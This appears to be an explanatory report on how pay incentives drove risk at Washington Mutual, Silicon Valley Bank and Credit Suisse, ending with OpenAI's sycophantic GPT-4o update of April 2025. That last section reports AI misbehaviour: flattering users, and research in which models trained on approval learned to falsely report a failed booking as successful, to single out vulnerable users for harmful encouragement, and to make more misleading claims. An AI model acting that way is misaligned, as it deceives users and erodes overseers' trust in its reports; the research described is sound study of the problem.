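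Long Beach, the bank's subprime lender, paid its sales staff commission at a rate that rose with their monthly lending. In 2004 the rate rose in steps from 0.4% for those who lent less than $900,000 in a month to 0.6% for those who lent more than $5 million. Someone who had lent $2.4 million would have earned $12,000. One more loan of $200,000 would have moved that person up a step and raised the commission to $14,300, assuming the new rate applied to the whole month's lending. That loan would then have added $2,300, more than twice the normal commission, however likely the borrower was to default. Long Beach also gave its top sellers a bonus linked to the parent company's shares. They could turn the bonus into cash over three years, so some of their pay was deferred, but it still depended on volume.

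Washington Mutual paid its own loan officers most for selling its riskier products. These products included option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. Officers earned extra for loans with a penalty for early repayment, and from 2007 they shared the gain if they persuaded a customer to accept a higher interest rate than the bank required.

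The quality controllers who checked the loans also had a reason to hurry. Diane Kosch, a controller at Long Beach, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that controllers earned a bonus based on the number of files they reviewed. A manager told her to spend 15 minutes on each file, which she thought was too little, and some of her colleagues spent ten.

Washington Mutual had plenty of warnings. In *Statement of James G. Vanasek*, Vanasek (2010) says that he was the bank's chief credit officer and later its chief risk officer until the end of 2005. In 2004, when the bank was advertising "the power of yes", he told thousands of its managers that this had to be balanced with "the wisdom of no". Early in 2005 the chief credit officer complained that aggressive sales staff kept blocking attempts to enforce stricter lending standards. The bank's regulator repeatedly raised similar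 concerns from 2004 to 2008. The bank promised to correct the problems but did not, and the regulator took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars.

The most specific warning was about fraud. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *WaMu bank executives aware of rampant fraud*, an internal investigation in 2005 found fraud in 58% of mortgages at one California office and 83% at another. The results went to David Schneider, the head of home lending. The bank did nothing, and two years later a review of the second office still found a fraud rate of 62%. In November 2006, when subprime borrowers were already falling behind, Schneider wrote to the sales staff praising their sales of higher-margin loans and asking for more by the end of the year. He later told the Senate that the bank had adopted more cautious policies as the market weakened.

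The commissions were not the only cause of this. Washington Mutual had decided to make riskier loans because they earned more, and it designed the pay to that end. There was no comparison group, and the bank changed its lending standards and sold many of its loans while the commissions were in force. Based on the trials, paying for volume probably made the lending worse, but we cannot tell from them by how much.

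The warnings are strong evidence against honest error, at least for executives who received them. The loan sales also suggest risk-shifting, because the buyers bore much of the loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Washington Mutual created ‘mortgage time bomb,’ Senate panel says* reports that the bank sometimes sold investors securities containing loans it knew were fraudulent, without telling them. Short-termism is also a plausible explanation, because Kerry Killinger, the chief executive, received nearly $100 million between 2003 and 2008, including $15 million in severance pay.

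### How rising house prices hid the defaults

Washington Mutual could pay loan officers by volume for years because rising house prices kept bad loans from becoming defaults. Suppose a family borrows $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house and finds after a year that it cannot afford the payments. If the house is now worth $220,000, the family can sell it or take out a new mortgage, and repay the lender in full. The lender records a successful loan and may collect a penalty for early repayment. If the house has instead fallen to $180,000, the same family with the same loan cannot repay the debt by selling, and no sensible lender will refinance it.

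A default of this kind requires both a borrower who cannot pay and a house that no longer covers the debt. If q is the share of borrowers who cannot keep up their payments, and s is the share of those who can neither sell nor refinance, then

default rate = q × s

In this hypothetical example, paying for volume doubles q from 10% to 20%. The table uses invented values of s for a rising and a falling market.

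| | Careful lending (q = 10%) | Lending for volume (q = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| House prices rising (s = 5%) | 0.5% | 1% |
| House prices falling (s = 80%) | 8% | 16% |

The worse lending costs half a percentage point while prices rise, which a manager could easily put down to chance, and eight points once they fall. Falling prices also affect nearly all the borrowers at once, so making more loans gives the bank little protection, and thousands of small risks become a tail risk for the whole bank. The small businesses in New England had less opportunity to hide their troubles this way, which may be why that bank's risk managers noticed the problem within a year.

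Thorson (2010), the US Treasury's inspector general, said in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* that the crisis started when house prices stopped rising and borrowers in trouble could no longer refinance. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that delinquencies at Washington Mutual surged when prices stopped climbing in late 2006, and the bank began to lose money the next year.

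In *Written Statement of Kerry K. Killinger*, Killinger (2010) told the Senate that the bank had produced "solid financial results" over most of his 18 years in charge. During a housing boom, such results were weak evidence that the loans were sound. The 2005 fraud investigation was much better evidence of their quality, because a false statement of income can be found by checking the file, whatever the house is now worth.

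## Bank pay rules after 2009 and the failures of 2023

Governments responded to the crisis as though short-termism had been the main fault in bankers' pay. In 2009 an expert group led by Jacques de Larosière and advising the European Commission said that most incentives had encouraged financial firms to act "in a short-term perspective". According to Becht and colleagues, the group wanted pay to reflect several years' results and to match shareholders' interests more closely. Most of the rules that followed delayed bonuses, let banks take them back, or gave shareholders more say over them.

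### How the rules were meant to work

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, set the model for later bank pay rules. It called on large banks to defer roughly 40% to 60% of senior staff's variable pay, such as bonuses, for at least three years, and to award more than half of all their variable pay in shares or similar instruments.

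Suppose a banker earns a $1m bonus and the bank defers $600,000 of it, paying a third in each of the next three years. If a loss emerges after the first deferred payment, the bank can cancel the other two, leaving the banker with $600,000 in total. If the loss emerges in the fourth year, the banker already has the full $1m. A position with a 5% yearly chance of disaster has only about a 14% chance of failing within three years. Deferral therefore works much better against losses that soon follow a bad decision than against tail risks.

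Clawback applies to money that a bank has already paid. Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US reform law of 2010, requires listed companies to recover executive pay that was based on accounts that later proved wrong. The rule covers three years and doesn't require proof of misconduct, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not complete it until 2022. It also doesn't address the main problem with tail risks, because a bank that correctly reports a profit one year and loses ten times as much the next has no false accounts to restate.

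In 2013 the European Union capped bankers' variable pay at the level of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed. A smaller possible bonus should give a banker less reason to gamble, but a bank can make up for the cap by raising salaries, which it cannot easily cut after a bad year. In 2019 the EU extended the deferral period for senior staff's bonuses to five years.

Shareholder votes on pay can limit risk-taking only if shareholders want less risk than managers do. The votes are advisory in the United States but became binding in Switzerland after a referendum in 2013.

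Britain has since relaxed its rules. Its regulators abolished the bonus cap in October 2023, arguing that it had pushed up fixed pay and left banks less able to cut costs in a downturn. Two years later they shortened the period over which the most senior bankers' bonuses are deferred, from up to eight years to four.

### The unfinished American rule

The Dodd-Frank Act also contained a broader provision, Section 956, which required six agencies to ban pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial firms with at least $1 billion of assets. The agencies had until April 2011 to do this. They proposed rules in 2011 and again in 2016 but never finished them.

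The 2016 draft set stricter requirements for larger firms, with thresholds at $50 billion and $250 billion of assets (American Bankers Association, *ABA Banking Journal*, 2024). Firms in the top two groups would have had to defer some pay, limit the size of awards, and be able to cancel or recover them (JD Supra, *Agencies Issue Joint Proposal to Curb Incentive-Based Compensation*).

Besides top executives, the draft covered "significant risk-takers". Madden, in *Regulating Financial Sector Incentive Compensation a Decade After Dodd-Frank*, explains that an employee could qualify by being among the best-paid 5% at the largest firms (2% at the next-largest group) or by having authority to commit at least 0.5% of the firm's capital. At a bank with $20 billion of capital, anyone who could commit $100m would qualify, including a trader on fairly modest pay.

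In May 2024 several of the agencies proposed the 2016 text again, in a notice published by the OCC (2024), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them. The law firm Troutman (2024) pointed out that the rule could not move forward unless all six agencies proposed it. A member of Congress asked Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chairman, whether he would help finish the rule. Powell said he would first "like to understand the problem we're solving".

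The rule has made little progress since then. The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) reported that it had moved to the SEC's long-term agenda. In *Bank Regulation* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged all six agencies to finish the rule, and they agreed. But in December 2025 the SEC told the GAO that it saw no need for further action, and in March 2026 the Federal Reserve had nothing new to report.

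Part of the dispute is about how specific the rule should be. Some of the agencies' leaders want general principles and others want detailed requirements. The American Bankers Association objected that the 2016 draft ignored how banks differ in their businesses and risks.

### Did the rules reduce risk?

The best evidence in favour of deferral comes from Britain. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared British banks with firms outside the rules, before and after regulators began to require deferral. The banks' contribution to risk in the financial system fell, but more of their chief executives left. Banks also faced tougher capital rules and closer supervision in those years, so deferral may explain only part of the fall in risk.

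The European cap seems to have achieved less. In *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (2023), Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner found that banks made up for smaller bonuses with higher fixed pay. More executives left, mainly chief executives of banks that were doing badly. The three researchers found no fall in risk-taking at the banks but call that evidence only suggestive.

Deferral can also make managers less careful, as Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) explain in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. A bank learns more about a manager's decisions by waiting, but the manager would rather have the money now. Someone who discounts future money at 10% a year values $1m in five years at about $620,000, so the bank must promise $1.61m to match $1m paid today. This makes it more expensive to reward careful risk management, so the bank may accept less of it.

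In their model, moderate deferral reliably helps if the manager has good job offers elsewhere. The bank must then pay the manager a lot anyway, and waiting lets it base that pay on better information. Without such offers, the effect depends on how quickly information about the manager's decisions arrives. Very long deferral always backfires. Deferral showed a similar weakness in Cole and colleagues' study of Indian loan officers, whose extra spending on information disappeared when they had to wait three months for their pay.

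### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and held their deposits. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, while interest rates were very low, and put most of the new deposits into long-term securities. When rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and customers began to withdraw money. The bank, whose parent company had about $212 billion of assets, failed on 10 March 2023.

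Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns and included no measure of risk, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review that April. The review also states that managers "were not compensated to manage the bank's risk" (quoted in Bank Director's *How Boards Can Address Compensation Risk*, 2023). The GAO reports that long-term awards made up about 61% of executives' pay, and that half of each award depended on return on equity and half on shareholder returns, both measured over three years. The bank paid the awards in shares and deferred them, much as reformers had recommended.

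SVB also set limits on how much it could lose if interest rates changed, and had broken its long-term limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its model to assume that deposits would stay longer. To see why this helped, consider a bank with $100 of securities and $90 of deposits. Its loss when interest rates rise is roughly

loss = (Dₛ × $100 − D_d × $90) × rise in rates

Here Dₛ and D_d are the durations of the securities and deposits, which measure how strongly their values respond to interest rates. Low-interest deposits that stay for years become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, so they offset some of its loss on securities. If, for example, the durations were 5 and 2 years, a one-percentage-point rise in rates would cost the bank $3.20. If the bank assumed a deposit duration of 4 years instead, its estimated loss would fall to $1.40, although it would hold the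 same securities and deposits. If depositors could leave at once, the loss would be about $5.

SVB also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. Early in 2022 its managers expected higher rates to increase the bank's interest income, but by October they expected that income to fall in the fourth quarter. The Federal Reserve concluded that they had acted to protect short-term profits instead of managing the underlying risk. When SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, management increased the bank's capacity to borrow but also adopted easier assumptions for the tests.

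On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and a plan to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. SVB paid senior executives millions of dollars in bonuses for 2022 on the day it failed, according to Bank Director's *What Silicon Valley Bank's Failure Means for Incentive Compensation* (2023).

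These decisions are some of the clearest evidence of short-termism since the crisis. The broken limits also make honest error a less likely explanation, because managers knew about the danger and changed how they measured it. It is less certain that the pay scheme caused these decisions. The GAO compared SVB with two other banks that failed that spring and seven similar banks, using 2021 figures for First Republic and 2022 figures for the rest.

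| | SVB | Signature | First Republic | Seven peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's pay | $9.9m | $8.7m | $17.8m | $9.2m (median) |
| Long-term awards as a share of executives' pay | 61% | 54% | 73% | 54% (median) |
| Any measure of risk in the pay plan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes at six |
| Shareholders' support for executive pay | 89% | 94% | 92% | At least 92% at six |

SVB was unusual in having no measure of risk in its executive pay, but one of its peers had none either, and two banks with such measures failed. At one of them, Signature, 34% of the annual bonus depended on non-financial goals that included prudent risk management. Such a measure does little good if the board rates executives highly on it while the bank's risks grow.

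Executives' share sales are weak evidence too. SVB's chief executive disposed of about $30.7m of shares between the start of 2021 and shortly before the bank failed, but he still held shares that had been worth about $22.8m at the end of 2022. Executives' disposals at SVB and First Republic in early 2023 were similar to those a year before, so they do not suggest a rush to sell.

There is less evidence of risk-shifting, in which a bank gambles with its creditors' money. Most of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so its customers had reason to worry about its risks, though few did until the end. The authorities protected the uninsured depositors, and the estimated cost of the SVB and Signature failures was $22.4 billion. But nothing in the Federal Reserve's summary suggests that SVB's managers had counted on this protection, and they tried to raise new equity, which a risk-shifting bank would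 avoid.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had adopted more of the recommended pay rules than SVB, but it failed nine days after SVB did. In 2012 it introduced long-term awards that vested after five years and deferred share bonuses that it could take back after poor results. Its shareholders also voted actively, and in 2017, after losses in 2015 and 2016, 40% of votes went against the pay report.

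The board responded by tying pay more closely to what shareholders wanted. It removed the bank's capital ratio from the long-term awards and put more weight on profitability, including return on equity. It also raised the number of shares the chief executive had to hold from 350,000 to 500,000. Opposition fell below 20% in the next two years.

Removing the capital ratio mattered because a bank with less capital earns a higher return on equity from the same profit, which makes the weaker bank look more successful. If a bank earns 0.5% of its assets, its return on equity is 5% when equity is 10% of assets and 10% when equity is 5%.

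Credit Suisse lost $5 billion in March 2021 when the investment firm Archegos collapsed. Around the same time it had to close four funds linked to the finance company Greensill, freezing $10 billion of clients' money. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, found that the bank had overruled or ignored risk officers who raised concerns. The head of the board's risk committee resigned hours before the 2021 shareholders' meeting, where only about 53% of votes supported the pay report. The bank still awarded more than CHF 2 billion in variable pay for 2021.

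Confidence in Credit Suisse collapsed after rumours spread on social media in October 2022. Clients withdrew CHF 138 billion in the last three months of the year, and the run resumed in March 2023, after SVB failed. The Swiss authorities supplied more than CHF 50 billion of emergency funding and arranged for UBS to take over the bank. Over ten years, Credit Suisse had paid CHF 33 billion in variable pay while losing a total of CHF 2.1 billion.

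Becht and colleagues argue that the rules helped cause this failure by making managers serve shareholders, who gained from risk. But their own account of the bank includes evidence against this view. FINMA found that variable pay mostly followed what rival banks paid, with the bank's performance "only playing a secondary role", so pay cannot have tied managers tightly to shareholders. Credit Suisse could also depart from FINMA's pay principles if it explained why, and it did so, which makes it a poor test of strict rules.

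Becht and colleagues also describe the withdrawals as a "competence run", in which clients had lost faith in the managers rather than in the bank's solvency. Such a run fits poor management at least as well as risk-shifting. Investors seem to have misjudged the bank too, since its shares moved with those of other European banks for most of the period.

Credit Suisse's shareholders received something from UBS, while holders of about $17 billion of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds lost everything. The Swiss authorities chose that outcome in the rescue, and it reversed the usual order in which shareholders lose first. The outcome therefore does not settle whether shareholders had shifted risk onto bondholders, although it looks that way.

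### Why paying in shares may increase risk

Becht and colleagues' broader argument is stronger than their reading of Credit Suisse. The table shows their example of gambling for resurrection, in which a bank with $30 in assets and $30 in debts spends $10 on a project with a 10% chance of returning $80.

| | Project succeeds (10%) | Project fails (90%) | Expected value | Change from playing safe |
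|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets | $100 | $20 | $28 | −$2 |
| Creditors | $30 | $20 | $21 | −$9 |
| Shareholders | $70 | $0 | $7 | +$7 |

A manager who owns 1% of the shares expects to gain 7 cents from this bet. Making the manager hold the shares for five years delays the gain but does not make the bet less attractive. Raising the stake to 2% doubles the expected gain to 14 cents. Cancelling the shares if the bank fails has no effect, because they would already be worthless.

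The result changes if the manager also holds some of the bank's debt. A manager with 1% of the debt as well as 1% of the shares expects to lose 9 cents and gain 7, a net loss of 2 cents, which is 1% of the $2 loss to the bank as a whole. Becht and colleagues therefore propose paying executives partly in bonds that lose their value or turn into shares when the bank gets into trouble. In 2012, an EU expert group chaired by Erkki Liikanen observed that shareholders benefit from volatility and recommended something similar, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

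Credit Suisse already paid executives partly in a bond-like form, called contingent capital awards. A reform for 2022 limited these awards and cash together to CHF 2m per executive and required at least 70% of variable pay to be in shares. The bank's failure is therefore weak evidence of how executives would behave if much more of their pay were in bonds.

Becht and colleagues prefer to let deposit insurers nominate or appoint some of a bank's directors. A deposit insurer pays when a bank fails but gains nothing when a gamble succeeds. The French state already has seats on the board of Safran, an aerospace and defence company, and more powers than its 11% stake would give it. The danger is political interference. Germany's state-owned regional banks, whose boards included politicians with little financial knowledge, lost three times as much as private banks in 2007–2008. Becht and colleagues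 want experts from an independent insurer instead, but few countries have one with enough staff.

The example describes a bank with no equity left, where the incentive to gamble is strongest. The studies of shareholder-friendly boards in 2007–2009 suggest that this incentive can matter at healthier banks too. There is less evidence on pay since then. The GAO cites one study of 2006–2018 in which banks that tied more pay to return on equity took less risk, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument. That is only a correlation, and cautious banks may have chosen such pay for other reasons.

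### Other remedies

Higher capital requirements would reduce the incentive to gamble however managers were paid. Suppose the bank in the example had $40 of assets instead of $30 and still owed $30. If the project failed, the bank could just repay its creditors. Shareholders would start with $10 and expect to end with $8 if the bank took the bet, so they would reject it. About $7.80 of equity would be enough to deter them, but that is roughly a fifth of the bank's assets, a much larger share than most banks have.

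After the American failures, Admati, Hellwig and Portes proposed much higher capital requirements and tighter supervision. Becht and colleagues reply that regulators have repeatedly failed to set high enough requirements or to resist lobbying, and that economists dispute the cost of higher capital. They add that Credit Suisse met its capital requirements to the end. That shows only that the existing requirements did not prevent its failure, and FINMA had repeatedly worried about the low capital of Credit Suisse's main banking company.

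Shareholders have good reason to resist raising new capital. When the Italian bank UniCredit raised €7.5 billion in January 2012 to meet new capital targets, its existing shareholders lost about 28% in five trading days. Other European banks mostly met the targets by shrinking, selling assets or cutting dividends. Higher capital requirements can therefore reduce lending if regulators let banks choose how to meet them.

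Another problem with stronger supervision is that supervisors, too, can mistake good profits for safety. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, partly because profits were strong and the weaknesses had not yet caused losses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to make the bank fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

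According to the Federal Reserve, an outside review commissioned by the New York Fed after the 2008 crisis had already found this failing: too much deference to banks, "particularly during profitable periods". The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) made a similar point, recommending guidance that would make supervisors look at future risks as well as current financial results. In Switzerland, FINMA also lacked the power to block a bank's strategy, and had about forty full-time staff to supervise the country's two largest banks.

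Bad management may be a simpler explanation than bad incentives. The letter introducing the Federal Reserve (2023) review called SVB's failure a "textbook case of mismanagement". The bank grew faster than its risk controls, and had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. But incompetent managers would probably also make some mistakes that hurt short-term profits. At SVB, the new deposit assumptions, the removal of the hedges and the easier stress tests all hid a risk or helped near-term profits. Mismanagement and short-termism probably both contributed to the failure.

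If negligence is the problem, regulators could punish the executives responsible. In *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers*, Logue, Thomas and Zhang (2026) propose a civil penalty of five years' total pay for executives whose negligence makes a bank's collapse materially more likely. The penalty could be tripled for gross negligence or crime, and executives could not insure themselves against it. For SVB's chief executive, five years at his 2022 pay would have come to about $50m. The shares he still held when the bank failed had been worth less than half that at the end of 2022.

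Unlike pay in shares or bonds, this penalty would work at the roughly 86% of American banks that have no publicly traded shares. It would also apply to money an executive had received long before the failure. American regulators can already remove bankers and fine them for gross negligence, but they rarely use these powers. Logue and colleagues therefore want certain events to start the process automatically.

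The penalty would require regulators to judge a decision by what the executive knew or should have known at the time, so they would not punish an honest error. SVB broke its risk limits and altered its model, which would be strong evidence of negligence. But an executive who feared such a penalty would have a reason not to commission a risk study or put doubts in writing.

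## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

Supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's managers satisfactory partly because the bank's profits were strong. In April 2025 OpenAI made a similar mistake when it took its users' approval as a sign that an update was good. OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and its main product is the chatbot ChatGPT. The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot began to flatter users absurdly. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday to withdraw it.

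OpenAI explained the update twice within days, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. Later that year, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, so the story reflects people with reasons to defend OpenAI as well as to criticise it.

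### How users' ratings entered the training

OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a question and a scoring system gives each one a number, called the reward. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model produces whatever scores well, even if the score leaves out something OpenAI cares about.

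The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click after an answer. If w is the weight of the users' ratings, then in a simplified version

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user rating

Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can answer either candidly or with flattery. The scores in the table are invented.

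| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 8 | 5 |
| User rating | 5 | 9 |
| Reward if w = 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Reward if w = 40% | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Reward if w = 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The flattering answer wins once w passes about 43%. At 40% the candid answer is still slightly ahead, but if another change made the flattery more appealing and raised its rating from 9 to 10, the flattering answer would score 7.0 and win. At 20%, the candid answer would win even after that rise. Two changes can therefore look harmless when tested separately but cause trouble together.

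OpenAI thought something like this had happened. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries had a simpler explanation. They said the training had relied too heavily on conversations that users liked.

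### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gives a new version to a small number of users and measures their ratings, which answers they prefer and how much they use the product. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. Return visits had become an important measure by then, although Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues had objected when he began tracking usage in early 2023.

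The warning came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH seemed off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the people deciding on the release could have known that the problem was sycophancy.

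OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the impressions of a few experts. It released the update, called HH, because users had liked it, and admitted a week later that this was the wrong decision.

The warning was much vaguer than the ones Washington Mutual's executives received, which included measured rates of fraud, and nobody at OpenAI stood to gain from a release that the company would have to withdraw within days. These are reasons to call the release an honest error. But OpenAI's own rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was still working on its own tests and had none in its release process. Meanwhile, it closely tracked return visits, so an error toward flattery was fairly likely.

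### The withdrawal and the version that replaced it

Users complained at once. Late on Sunday OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an older version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The problem came to light faster than in any of the bank cases. When the New England bank paid its loan officers by volume, its risk managers took about a year to establish that the loans were worse, and UBS's mortgage desk looked profitable for longer than that. Anyone could recognise HH's flattery in a single answer, and hundreds of millions of people were using the product.

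The quick reversal was only partial, however. OpenAI went back to GG, an update from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August. The embarrassing version lasted a few days, but a milder form of the same fault continued for months and looks more like a bank's hidden risk.

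### Whether people want to be flattered

Oddly, HH did well with test users but badly with the public. Compliments may become irritating with repetition, which ratings of single answers would miss. OpenAI gave this explanation some support when it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Alternatively, the people who complained may have been a vocal minority, while most users went on enjoying the praise. OpenAI has not published the A/B results, which might help to decide between the two explanations.

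Some users did prefer the flattering model. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated people less, and some users said they felt they had lost a friend. Protests persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available, and users protested again when it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. By then, 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of hundreds of millions, which would make the group several times larger. People who seek out a discontinued model are not typical users, so their preference is weak evidence of what other users want.

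Researchers were studying sycophancy well before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sharma and others as evidence that people may reward answers that support their own biases, and that training on human feedback may contribute to sycophancy. They then tested what happens when a developer trains directly on users' ratings.

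### Experiments on training for approval

Williams and colleagues took a small model from Meta that had behaved safely in nearly all their tests and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told the model, as they would a therapist, about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

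Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to single them out for it while still giving everyone else sensible advice. An average rating would hardly reveal this. If approval rose by 30 percentage points among that 2% and stayed the same among the rest, the average would rise by 0.6 points, which a product team would probably read as a small improvement. The experiment made these users easier to recognise than they might be in life, because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

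The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy. Using a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation. The study appeared in November 2024, about five months before OpenAI's update. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated users were quite unrealistic, so the study showed that the problem was possible but not how common it would be.

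In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. The table shows a second version of the training, in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another AI model then checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

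| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

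Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models.

The figures in the paper's summary sound more dramatic than these. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, and for sales and elections it pairs the gain from one model or training method with the harm from another. Misleading sales pitches from Qwen became more common even though the model won hardly any more contests, so part of the increase may be a side effect of the training rather than something that helped it win. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the two effects.

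El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that the training worked on humans, but does not show whether they liked the false claims or simply the better writing.

Together, the two studies make OpenAI's explanation believable. A developer that rewards approval can get some dishonesty without ever asking for it. But the studies used much smaller models than GPT-4o, and they cannot show how much of that model's flattery came from the thumbs-up button.

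### What OpenAI changed and what it went on measuring

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Under the new rule, OpenAI could have blocked HH in April because of the Model Behavior team's doubts.

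Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found that a later model, GPT-5, was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI began searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, prompting users to take breaks, and alerting parents if a child seemed at risk.

The pressure to increase usage continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, because the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company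 looked at return visits because they showed that people found ChatGPT useful.

OpenAI's record falls between its own account and that of its harshest critics. The company accepted a drop in some users' enthusiasm when it released GPT-5, and it retired GPT-4o despite the protests, which a firm that cared only about usage would not have done. But it also set a target for raising daily use in under three months, though its own research had linked heavier use to harm. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), OpenAI had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so the study does not prove that heavy use hurt them, but it does make a rise in daily use poor evidence that users were doing well.

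### The lawsuits and what they have established

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These are press reports, so they cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied this and blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Californian court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to proceed together in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes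 eight of them, five of which are wrongful-death claims.

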